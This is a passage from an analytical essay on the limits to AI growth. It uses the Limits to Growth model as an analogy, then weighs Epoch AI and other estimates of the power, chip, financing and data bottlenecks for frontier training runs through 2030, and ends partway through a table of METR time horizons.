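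*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) accepts much of this. It lists the assumptions that opponents should attack: that the economy tends to grow exponentially, that physical limits exist, that overuse damages those limits, and that signals about them arrive late. It also reports a run with all the physical limits removed. Population levels off at almost 9 billion, and by 2080 the world produces 30 times the industrial output of 2000 with about the same use of resources. The book calls this run "Infinity In, Infinity Out" and considers its assumptions impossible.

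Even in that run, a shortage of workers to run the machines eventually stops industry. The world has 40 times as much industrial capital as in 2000 but only 1.5 times as many people. Labour had not limited industry in any other scenario. This limit could also be removed by assuming that each worker can handle rapidly growing amounts of capital.

In the model, relaxing one limit can speed up the approach to another, and several limits can arrive together after a series of successful fixes. Neither result is obvious from the model's assumptions. Both depend more on the links between the variables than on the exact size of any one limit. But the order in which the limits bind depends heavily on numbers that nobody knew.

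Actual industries provide better evidence for successive limits. In the 1972 book's account of whaling, crews hunted blue whales until they were scarce, moved on to fin whales in the 1940s, then to the smaller sei whales, and by the late 1960s were taking sperm whales in large numbers. The total catch alone would have been misleading, because the crews kept finding another species to hunt. But there was a visible warning, since they were using bigger, more powerful boats and killing more whales for less oil. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling.

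Later events fit the book's other example less well. American city centres ran out of land, so builders put up skyscrapers. Then the centres ran out of road space, so cities built expressways. Meadows and colleagues wrote that by 1970 crime, pollution and poverty had stopped the growth of most large cities, and that these problems had no technical solution. Detroit has shrunk a great deal since, but New York reached a record population of 8.8 million in 2020.

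### What later data can and cannot tell

In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared 30 years of data with the 1972 runs. The data followed the standard run fairly closely but were a poor fit for the runs with extensive technology or a stabilised population.

Herrington (2022) describes a newer comparison, published in 2021, which used the latest version of the model. It compared data with four scenarios: business as usual, business as usual with twice the resources, rapid technological progress, and a "stabilized world" in which people deliberately limit births and industrial output. The data were reasonably close to all four, but fitted the doubled-resources and rapid-technology scenarios best and the stabilized world worst. The doubled-resources scenario ends in a sharp collapse caused by pollution and the rapid-technology scenario in a more moderate decline,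 and the data could not distinguish between the two.

World3's equations show how the problem of early data and S-curves arises here too. Extraction takes a constant 5 per cent of capital until the world has used two-fifths of its resources. Until then, a world with twice the resources produces the same output. The 2004 version of the standard run reaches that point only in the late 2000s, and extraction needs little extra capital at first. Several of the scenarios that Herrington compared separate clearly only after 2020. Meadows and her co-authors make the same point when they suggest covering the right half of their graphs, since the simulated world that is about to collapse looks very successful up to 2000.

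A good fit during the growth years is weak evidence that collapse is coming, because a plain exponential curve would have fitted many of the same data. Turner and Herrington also had to use substitutes for World3's variables, such as carbon dioxide in the air for pollution in general, and nobody knows how many resources are left in total.

The years since 2020 offer a slightly better test. In the 2004 version of the standard run, investment stops keeping up with wear on factories around 2020, and population peaks at a little over 7 billion around 2030. The real population passed 8 billion in 2022, and world industrial output in 2025 was above its 2019 level. The modelers always said that the timing was unreliable, so this doesn't refute the model, but a forecaster who relied on its dates would have predicted the decline too early.

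To correct the timing, Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters in 2023 to match recent data better. The largest changes were to how long factories last, how long pollution takes to have an effect, and how quickly land becomes built up. Most variables then peaked higher and a few years later, but the model still overshot and collapsed. The recalibration kept the structure of the equations, so it could not test whether technology improves steadily, as the Sussex group argued, or whether users switch materials as prices rise.

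## What limits the supply of computing power, and what comes next?

Many of the numbers that determined which limit came first in World3 were guesses. Forecasters of AI's computing power have better data, because utilities and chipmakers publish their expansion plans. In August 2024, Epoch AI used such plans to ask whether the largest AI training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030.

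The largest runs at that time took about 5e25 FLOP (5 followed by 25 zeros). If they kept growing fourfold each year, they would reach about 2e29 FLOP after six more years. Such a run would exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded the rudimentary GPT-2 of 2019. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow in 2030, much as the barley table lists the yield that each nutrient would allow.

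### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI based its power estimate on published details of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, which used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chips of the day. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1.7 kilowatts, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 operations would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long, so the power requirement would grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

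American data centres could draw about 40 gigawatts at full load, and forecasts by utilities and analysts implied about 90 by 2030. Other uses would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might control a third of that and use four-fifths of its share for one training run. That would give the run 8 gigawatts, a little more than the 6 it would need.

A 2e29 run would also need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer can obtain at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million, and analysts expected Nvidia to ship no more than 2 million in 2024. Production at that time was limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors. Their makers' plans suggested that output of AI chips could grow by 30 to 100 per cent a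 year. Under Epoch AI's median projection, a run of 9e29 would be possible.

The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest known training set. Efficient training enlarges the model in proportion to its data, so using all of that text would allow a model 30 times larger and about 900 times as much computation. Images and video would allow more, but how much more is uncertain.

Latency is the delay while chips calculate and exchange results. Training processes batches of data one after another, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order, so adding chips does not shorten the sequence. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches. Beyond some size, a training run can't finish in the nine months that Epoch AI allowed.

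| Input | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with a 2e29 run |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 15 to 500 times |

The 2e29 run falls within the ranges for power, chips and data and well below the range for latency. Epoch AI therefore judged it feasible, and expected power to become the limit first and chips next. But the margins were thin, with the ceiling only about a third above the run for power and 4.5 times the run for chips. If both ceilings kept doubling every year while the compute used in runs kept quadrupling, the margins would halve each year. Power would then become the limit about five months after the 2e29 run, and chips about two years after it. The study therefore supports the trend up to 2030 but gives a reason to expect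 constraints soon afterwards.

### Supply grew faster than the plans

In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again projected a largest run of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. It estimated that such a run would need about 10 gigawatts, more than the 8 that the earlier study had expected one company to be able to get. The length of runs probably explains part of the difference. The earlier study assumed runs three times as long, but by 2025 they seemed to have settled at about two months. A developer who trains for much longer risks losing to a rival who starts later with better methods.

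Supply has also exceeded the earlier estimates, which deliberately assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. That total would exceed the power that the 2024 study estimated would be available for the best-supplied company's largest training run in 2030, although OpenAI's capacity is spread over many sites and about half of its computing power in 2025 went to serving customers.

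The pattern is similar for chips. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If that stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027, more than two years early. It is harder to know whether training runs have kept pace, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading developers' runs after early 2025.

### What is scarce in late 2026

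Fast-growing supply doesn't rule out a shortage. The computing power of new chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the record for a single site doubles every seven months, but demand may be growing faster. Prices, queues and delivery dates are better evidence of a shortage than supply growth is.

Renting an AI chip became about 30 per cent more expensive in the first months of 2026, even though new chips offer about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, which should make older ones cheaper to rent. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that belonged to its rival xAI, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Some of this shortage may reflect cautious buying, because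 developers have to pay for capacity before they know how much customers will want.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared how much text the world's chips could produce with how much customers want. It considered Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, running a large open model. At the end of 2025 they could produce about 20 billion tokens (word fragments) a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for requests of 25,000, and 500 million for requests of 128,000. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

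For the medium-length requests, capacity was therefore between 1.5 and 30 times demand. At those growth rates, demand would catch up with capacity in less than five months at the low end of that range and in about three years at the high end. More recent figures from Epoch AI are slightly more encouraging. Capacity for serving agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, though that is less than half the growth in demand.

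Agents are expensive to serve because of memory. While a chip generates an answer, it has to read the model and the whole request from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units wait for the data, as Gelsinger's fast processors did. Epoch AI estimates that memory read speed grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for arithmetic speed. As memory catches up, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

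Price increases are clearest in ordinary computer memory. According to the commentator Alderson, one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. According to the 2024 study, much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory came from factories that had been making ordinary memory. The AI industry seems to have eased the shortage of high-bandwidth memory partly by using up surplus capacity for ordinary memory. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports the investment bank Jefferies' view that the three remaining memory makers have unprecedented pricing power. Alderson expects little relief until new factories open in 2028.

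Chip factories are short of capacity too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Epoch AI ranked power first, but the evidence is mixed. Developers can afford it. By the 2024 estimate, building and fuelling a gas plant would add about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips it powers, rising to about 40 per cent by 2030. Delays are harder to avoid, since a new transmission line takes about ten years and a transformer up to two, and new gas plants wait in the same queue for a grid connection as solar projects. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site doubles every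 ten months. Power shortages probably delay particular sites more than they limit the total supply of computing power.

### Longer waits at every step

Waiting times can themselves be a hidden limit. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for more computing power at different levels of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical wait (years) |
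|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the wait for computing power. A developer who spends $20 million doesn't find out how long a chip factory takes to build, so the record of fast growth comes mostly from projects with short waits.

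Epoch AI argues that investors won't multiply their spending a thousandfold at once, because the returns are uncertain. They will raise it about tenfold at a time and see what each step earns before paying for the next. As the steps take longer, growth slows even if no input runs out. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer waits between steps, it would reach that amount around 2035.

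This slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, and Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year. Developers have also shortened some of the waits. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days.

Delivery dates for the largest sites fit the argument better. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, xAI's second site, would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in July, and that no site would exceed it until October 2027. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have the equivalent of 3.7 million, a little over three times the July figure. Doubling every seven months would have made it six times. This comparison may overstate the slowdown, because Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's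 AI computing power and developers can spread one training run over several sites.

### Growing by taking a larger share

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 suggests why the longer waits have mattered so little. A developer that rents an existing data centre doesn't have to wait for a new one to be built. As long as other users have most of the world's chips, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the total supply grows.

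OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was 22 to 30 per cent of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents probably in operation. Including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta would raise the share to 38 to 51 per cent. The rest served other purposes, such as recommending videos and running smaller models.

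Suppose that the leading developers use a quarter of the world's computing power, that theirs grows fourfold a year, and that the total grows 2.5-fold. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/2.5, or 1.6, each year. It reaches 40 per cent after one year, 64 per cent after two and 100 per cent after just under three, around the end of 2028. From then on they can grow only as fast as the total. The formula is the one that dated the kink in the two-input example:

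years = ln(highest possible share / starting share) / ln(developers' growth / total growth)

| Starting share | Developers' growth per year | Total growth per year | Highest possible share | Years until they reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4× | 2.5× | 100% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 4× | 2.5× | 60% | 1.9 |
| 15% | 4× | 2.5× | 100% | 4.0 |
| 45% | 4× | 2.5× | 100% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 4× | 3.3× | 100% | 7.2 |
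| 25% | 3× | 2.5× | 100% | 7.6 |

The date depends much more on the two growth rates than on the starting share. The 3.3 in the table is the average yearly growth of all installed AI computing power since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but that average includes a surge in 2023. If sales of new chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of the installed total should drift down towards 2.5. Among the developers, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If OpenAI tripled its spending in 2026 and chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective, its computing power would nearly quadruple again.

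A share of 100 per cent is unrealistic, since the other users won't all give up their chips. The calculation also assumes that the developers' demand doesn't affect how fast the total supply grows. But their bids raise prices and give TSMC and the cloud companies a reason to expand, so the total could start growing faster before the developers run out of room to increase their share.

Training runs can grow faster than the total supply of computing power, but only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers use most of their research computing for other work, so a run can grow by taking a larger share of what its developer already has. *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading run used only about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while it lasted, and concluded that runs could keep outgrowing the total. At that report's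 growth rates of 4 to 5 times a year for runs and 2.3 times for capacity, one run would need 26 per cent of the world's capacity at some point between late 2028 and the end of 2029, which is the largest share the 2024 study expected one run to get.

AI's share has also been growing further down the supply chain, in data-centre capacity and chip production. At the end of 2023, AI used about 8 per cent of North American data-centre capacity. If its power use multiplies by 1.5 to 2 each year while total capacity grows 15 per cent a year, AI would need all of that capacity between 2028 and 2033. In 2024, Nvidia's H100s took only about 5 per cent of the output of the TSMC process that made them. Advanced chip production as a whole grows by perhaps 5 to 20 per cent a year.

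These shares show how comparing growth rates can identify the wrong bottleneck. A teaching calculator from Stanford applies Liebig's law to AI computing, with annual growth of 45 per cent for chips, 35 for networks, 28 for memory bandwidth and 15 for energy. The result is energy, because it grows slowest, although AI could still expand into most of the existing power supply. Its creators call the calculator a "pedagogical toy".

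### Can anyone keep paying?

Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of computing power, their supply can grow fourfold only if the whole industry's does. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. It would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7 per cent of today's world output.

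Until recently the large cloud companies paid for most of their expansion out of income. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which found that capital spending was growing about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, about 23 per cent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Jefferies expected AI spending to take 92 per cent of American cloud companies' cash flow in 2026, up from 41 per cent in 2023. At Amazon, the cash left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

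Growth was also using up the companies' spare cash, which had hidden how much lenders and shareholders would provide. The companies turned to borrowing, leasing and selling shares (FactSet, 2026), and Alphabet alone raised $85 billion in equity. The Information reported in May that money was replacing computing power as the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, so the growth OpenAI expects by 2027 could cost its suppliers about $500 billion.

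Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which makes it easier for the company to find backers. I find this convincing for one or two more years of growth at the leading developers, but it is weaker evidence that the whole industry could double its spending every year.

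Analysts expect the cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027. A chart from the investment firm Vanguard shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, then staying at roughly $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion, because official solar forecasts also predicted a plateau and were wrong, and Wall Street's estimate of 2026 capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

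We can roughly estimate how much each limit would slow AI by assuming that the growth of time horizons slows in proportion to that of the leading developers' computing power. Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, while computing power grows fourfold a year. If developers could no longer increase their share of the total supply, their computing power would grow only 2.5-fold a year and the doubling time would rise to about 5.4 months, well short of the eight months that would count as a clear slowdown. If cloud companies also limited their spending to their cash flow, computing power would eventually grow about 1.6-fold a year and horizons would double every 11 months. If spending stayed flat, better chips alone would increase computing power about 1.3-fold a year, and horizons would double about every 19 months. Better algorithms could make up for part of the loss.

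## Could a shortage of data be hiding behind a shortage of compute?

If the leading developers find the money and chips to keep increasing the computing power behind their largest training runs fourfold a year, they will need more data to train on. So far they have bought chips as fast as suppliers could deliver them and collected most of their text from the web at little cost, as buyers would if chips were scarce and text was not. Whether a shortage of text is hiding behind the shortage of chips depends on how much text there is and how quickly larger runs use it up.

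### How much text a training run needs

In 2022 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. Their answer, known as the Chinchilla rule after one of their models, was about 20 tokens for each parameter, as the model's internal numbers are called. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out the adjustments. With C for compute, N for parameters and D for tokens,

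C = 6 × N × D and N = D / 20

Substituting for N gives C = 6D²/20, so

D = √(20C / 6)

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to forecast the demand for text. Demand grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute needs only twice the text. A run of 1e26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens to train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters. The table extends this calculation, starting from runs of about 5e25 FLOP in mid-2024 and assuming a stock of 300 trillion tokens of usable text.

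| Date, if runs grow fourfold a year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1e26 | 18 trillion | 6% |
| Early 2026 | 4e26 | 37 trillion | 12% |
| Early 2027 | 1.6e27 | 73 trillion | 24% |
| Early 2028 | 6.4e27 | 146 trillion | 49% |
| Early 2029 | 2.6e28 | 292 trillion | 97% |

A year before the text runs out, half of it is still unused. The training results give no warning either. Researchers predict a model's error with a formula of the form

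error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants that they fit to past runs. The size of the stock doesn't appear in it, so developers with 300 trillion and 3,000 trillion tokens would be as hard to tell apart until 2029 as the two barley fields.

After that, progress would slow gradually. A developer could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in an update under the same title, estimate that this would bring at most about as much improvement as 100 times more compute would if text were plentiful. Larger models can therefore partly make up for a shortage of text, as in the blended plant shortages. Still, the run of 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible for 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the stock.

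### How much text there is

The 300 trillion comes from that 2024 update, which gives a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, which they put at about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that a developer could use 10 to 40 per cent of this without making the model worse. They then multiplied the result by 3 to 5, because a model can learn something from training on the same text again.

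Epoch AI still used the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens in 2025. An independent tally, Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), put all high-quality web text at perhaps 60 to 160 trillion tokens, which agrees well with the 50 to 200 trillion the other method gives before allowing for rereading.

A training run of 3e27 FLOP would use up a stock of 100 trillion tokens, and a run of 3e29 FLOP would use up 1,000 trillion. If training compute grows fourfold a year, runs would reach those sizes in mid-2027 and late 2030, so a tenfold difference in the stock changes the date it runs out by only 3.3 years.

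A bigger worry is that the estimate has already changed a lot. In 2022 the same group put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated books and papers, which Villalobos and colleagues say raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. The old limit had depended on the training practices of the time, much as the limit on lens apertures in lithography had depended on current practice.

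### What moves the date

With compute growing fourfold a year, usable text runs out a year later for each doubling of the supply and a year earlier for each doubling of the amount a run uses.

The allowance for rereading is the weakest part of the 300 trillion estimate. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained models of up to 600 million parameters and found that the benefit of rereading shrinks as models grow. By their fitted formula, unlimited rereading is worth about four extra copies of the text to a model of 600 million parameters, about one and a half to a model of 7 billion, and about a fifth of a copy to a model of a trillion. The trillion-parameter model is more than 1,600 times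 the size of the largest they trained, so only the downward trend deserves much trust.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that cutting the amount of unique text hurt large models more than small ones, so a developer who tests for a data shortage on small models will tend to underestimate it. The error formula above cannot reproduce this effect, because it adds separate terms for model size and text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that beyond some point another pass over the same text does harm, and the compute is better used on a larger model.

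Many developers also use more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. They overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens, because a smaller model costs less to run for customers. Meta overtrained its Llama 3 70B model tenfold.

Mixture-of-experts models need more text too. They contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so the compute per token depends only on the active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that the best number of active parameters falls as more of the sub-networks are idle, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirmed this at five compute budgets. If the best number halves, training with the same compute takes twice as much text.

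| Change | Effect | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading stops helping | The stock falls from 300 to about 100 trillion | 1.6 years earlier |
| Developers overtrain fivefold | A run uses 2.2 times the text | 1.2 years earlier |
| Active parameters halve | A run uses twice the text | 1 year earlier |
| Training methods make each token worth 1.3 times as much | The stock grows by 30 per cent | 0.4 years later |

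The 1.3 is the gain that Xu and colleagues estimate for hiding random words during training, which discourages memorisation.

Together, the first three changes would have exhausted the text in 2025. Developers kept releasing better models, but that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because they don't have to overtrain. A developer who runs short of text can train a larger model on less of it and pay more to serve each customer, which would make the shortage of text look like a need for more chips.

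### Text that models write

Synthetic text is the most direct substitute for human text, but careless use of it leads to model collapse. When each model learns from the output of the one before, rare words and facts drop out and the text becomes more uniform. Recent methods avoid this by having a model rewrite human documents instead of writing new ones from scratch.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained small models on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule prescribes. They trained a second model to rewrite that text, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model being trained. Training on the rewrites was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as training on the original text again. At the two larger sizes, 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, the rewrites worked better than an equal amount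 of new web text. If the largest models gained as much, the date would be about two years later.

Researchers disagree about whether rewriting human text helps to train large models. Qin and colleagues projected from their small models that it would be useless above about 7 billion parameters. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, then trained a model of 22 billion parameters on text that was 32 per cent rewrites, and it predicted unseen text better than the same model trained on human text alone. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that had written the rewrites, with a tenth of that model's training compute. But the rewriter had learned from much more code than the new model's human text contained, so some of the gain came from human data passed on through the rewrites.

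A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues removed most of that advantage. They fixed the human text at 5 billion tokens and used a rewriter of the same size as the final model, trained on the same text. The only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model. Final models trained on human text alone got worse after about three passes over it. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, mixing in rewrites worked better than any number of passes over the human text alone. As the compute budget grew eightfold, the best share of rewrites in the largest model's training text rose from 13 to 71 per cent. At the largest budget, about four-fifths of the compute went into writing the rewrites and training on them.

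This is good evidence that compute can replace fresh text when text is very scarce, but the models were small, and the gains were smaller on a different collection of web text. Rewriting also cannot add facts that the human text never contained.

### Pictures, video and conversations

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that such material would triple the data supply, which would delay a shortage by 1.6 years. Its 2025 report suggested that the supply would grow at least tenfold, delaying a shortage by at least 3.3 years, if a token of video improves a model's valuable abilities about as much as a token of text.

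Recent experiments suggest that training on visual data does little to improve how models handle text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared models at six sizes, with and without visual content in their training data. The visual content improved performance on visual tasks, and the gain grew with compute, but performance on plain text hardly changed. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that visual data did not harm language ability and improved answers to questions about images. Text seems to help visual understanding more than visual data helps language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), raising the share of text from zero to 80 per cent improved every measure of visual understanding. Training on video may therefore keep chips in use for years without relieving a shortage of text.

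Private conversations are another large reserve. Social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using them would delay a bottleneck by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use them, because doing so would violate users' privacy, the quality is lower, and rival companies each own part of the data.

Developers also have their customers' conversations. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or some 37 trillion a year. Most of the words in these conversations come from the model, so training on them is another way of training on synthetic data. The new information is in what the customer typed and whether the answer worked, but a transcript often doesn't show whether it worked.

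### Practice tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at problems, so developers mainly need practice environments, the software in which the model acts and is scored. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on problems containing tens of millions of human-written tokens, and the model generated trillions of tokens attempting them.

But good tasks are scarce. Epoch AI calls creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, and warns that extra compute would be largely wasted unless they are varied and of high quality. Test sets for agents usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that this is far too few for training and that developers will have to generate environments automatically.

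Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of training on one task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task therefore wastes much more on compute. Mechanize sells RL tasks and has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. It implies that tasks and compute are poor substitutes for each other, so a shortage of tasks could be hidden behind a shortage of compute.

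Supply is responding quickly, though. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* counts more than 35 companies that have started selling environments. Some build copies of shopping and delivery websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. The shortage is likely to last longest for tasks such as legal argument and research planning, because writing a program that can judge them is much harder than copying a website.

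### A wall, or something that compute can make?

Forecasters who expect a data wall can point to the square-root rule and to a stock of data that grows by at most about 10 per cent a year while demand doubles. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80 per cent chance that developers will use all of the public text between 2026 and 2032. Yu and Xiong think the shift from scarce compute to scarce data is already under way, and quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever: "We've achieved peak data." *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) predicts that the largest models will be severely undertrained for lack of data. The newest experiments strengthen this case, since training repeatedly on the same text helps large models less and training on images does little to improve performance on text.

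The opposing view is that developers can now use chips to make data. Epoch AI expects human text to run out, possibly before 2030, but argues that compute can keep growing as long as either synthetic or visual data proves useful. Even Villalobos and colleagues expect new methods to succeed, because developers will spend far more on them once text is scarce. Much better methods are possible, since people learn from far less language than models do. Educating Silicon estimates that a 20-year-old has taken in about 200 million tokens of language, one 75,000th of what Meta used for Llama 3, although people also learn from sight and touch.

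The disagreement depends on where new information comes from. Rewriting a document can help a model learn what the original contained, while running a model's code or checking its proof can produce information that nobody had written down. DeepMind's AlphaZero was able to learn chess and Go just by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Compute can therefore produce valuable data wherever a reliable check exists, but elsewhere it mostly makes better use of existing text. A shortage of text for pretraining looks likely around the end of the decade, but the case that a lack of data will limit AI progress as a whole is weaker.

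Spending may show when data replaces compute as the bottleneck. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not reversed. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, while its deal for the Colossus data centres alone costs up to $15 billion a year. This suggests that data is not the bottleneck yet, but doesn't rule out a later shortage.

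## Did reasoning models hide a slowdown in pretraining?

A shortage of text would slow pretraining around the end of the decade. By some accounts, pretraining already slowed in 2024, but few people outside the AI companies noticed because a different kind of training took over.

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers 30 times as much per word of input as for its standard model, GPT-4o. It stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

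A smaller step from GPT-4 to Orion was predictable, though, because each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error by a roughly fixed proportion. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, while Orion probably took about ten times that of GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half the earlier step. Orion may have been roughly as good as the old pattern implied and still have been poor value for money.

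OpenAI had found a better use for its chips than a larger pretraining run. On 12 September 2024 it had released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, and additional chips now improved its models more through reinforcement learning than through pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. So the slowdown in pretraining was at least partly a choice, which makes it weaker evidence of a limit than a failed run would be.

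METR's time horizons show how abruptly the pace changed. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated them on 228 tasks instead of 170. The last row of this table uses Planned Obsolescence's figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 18 |
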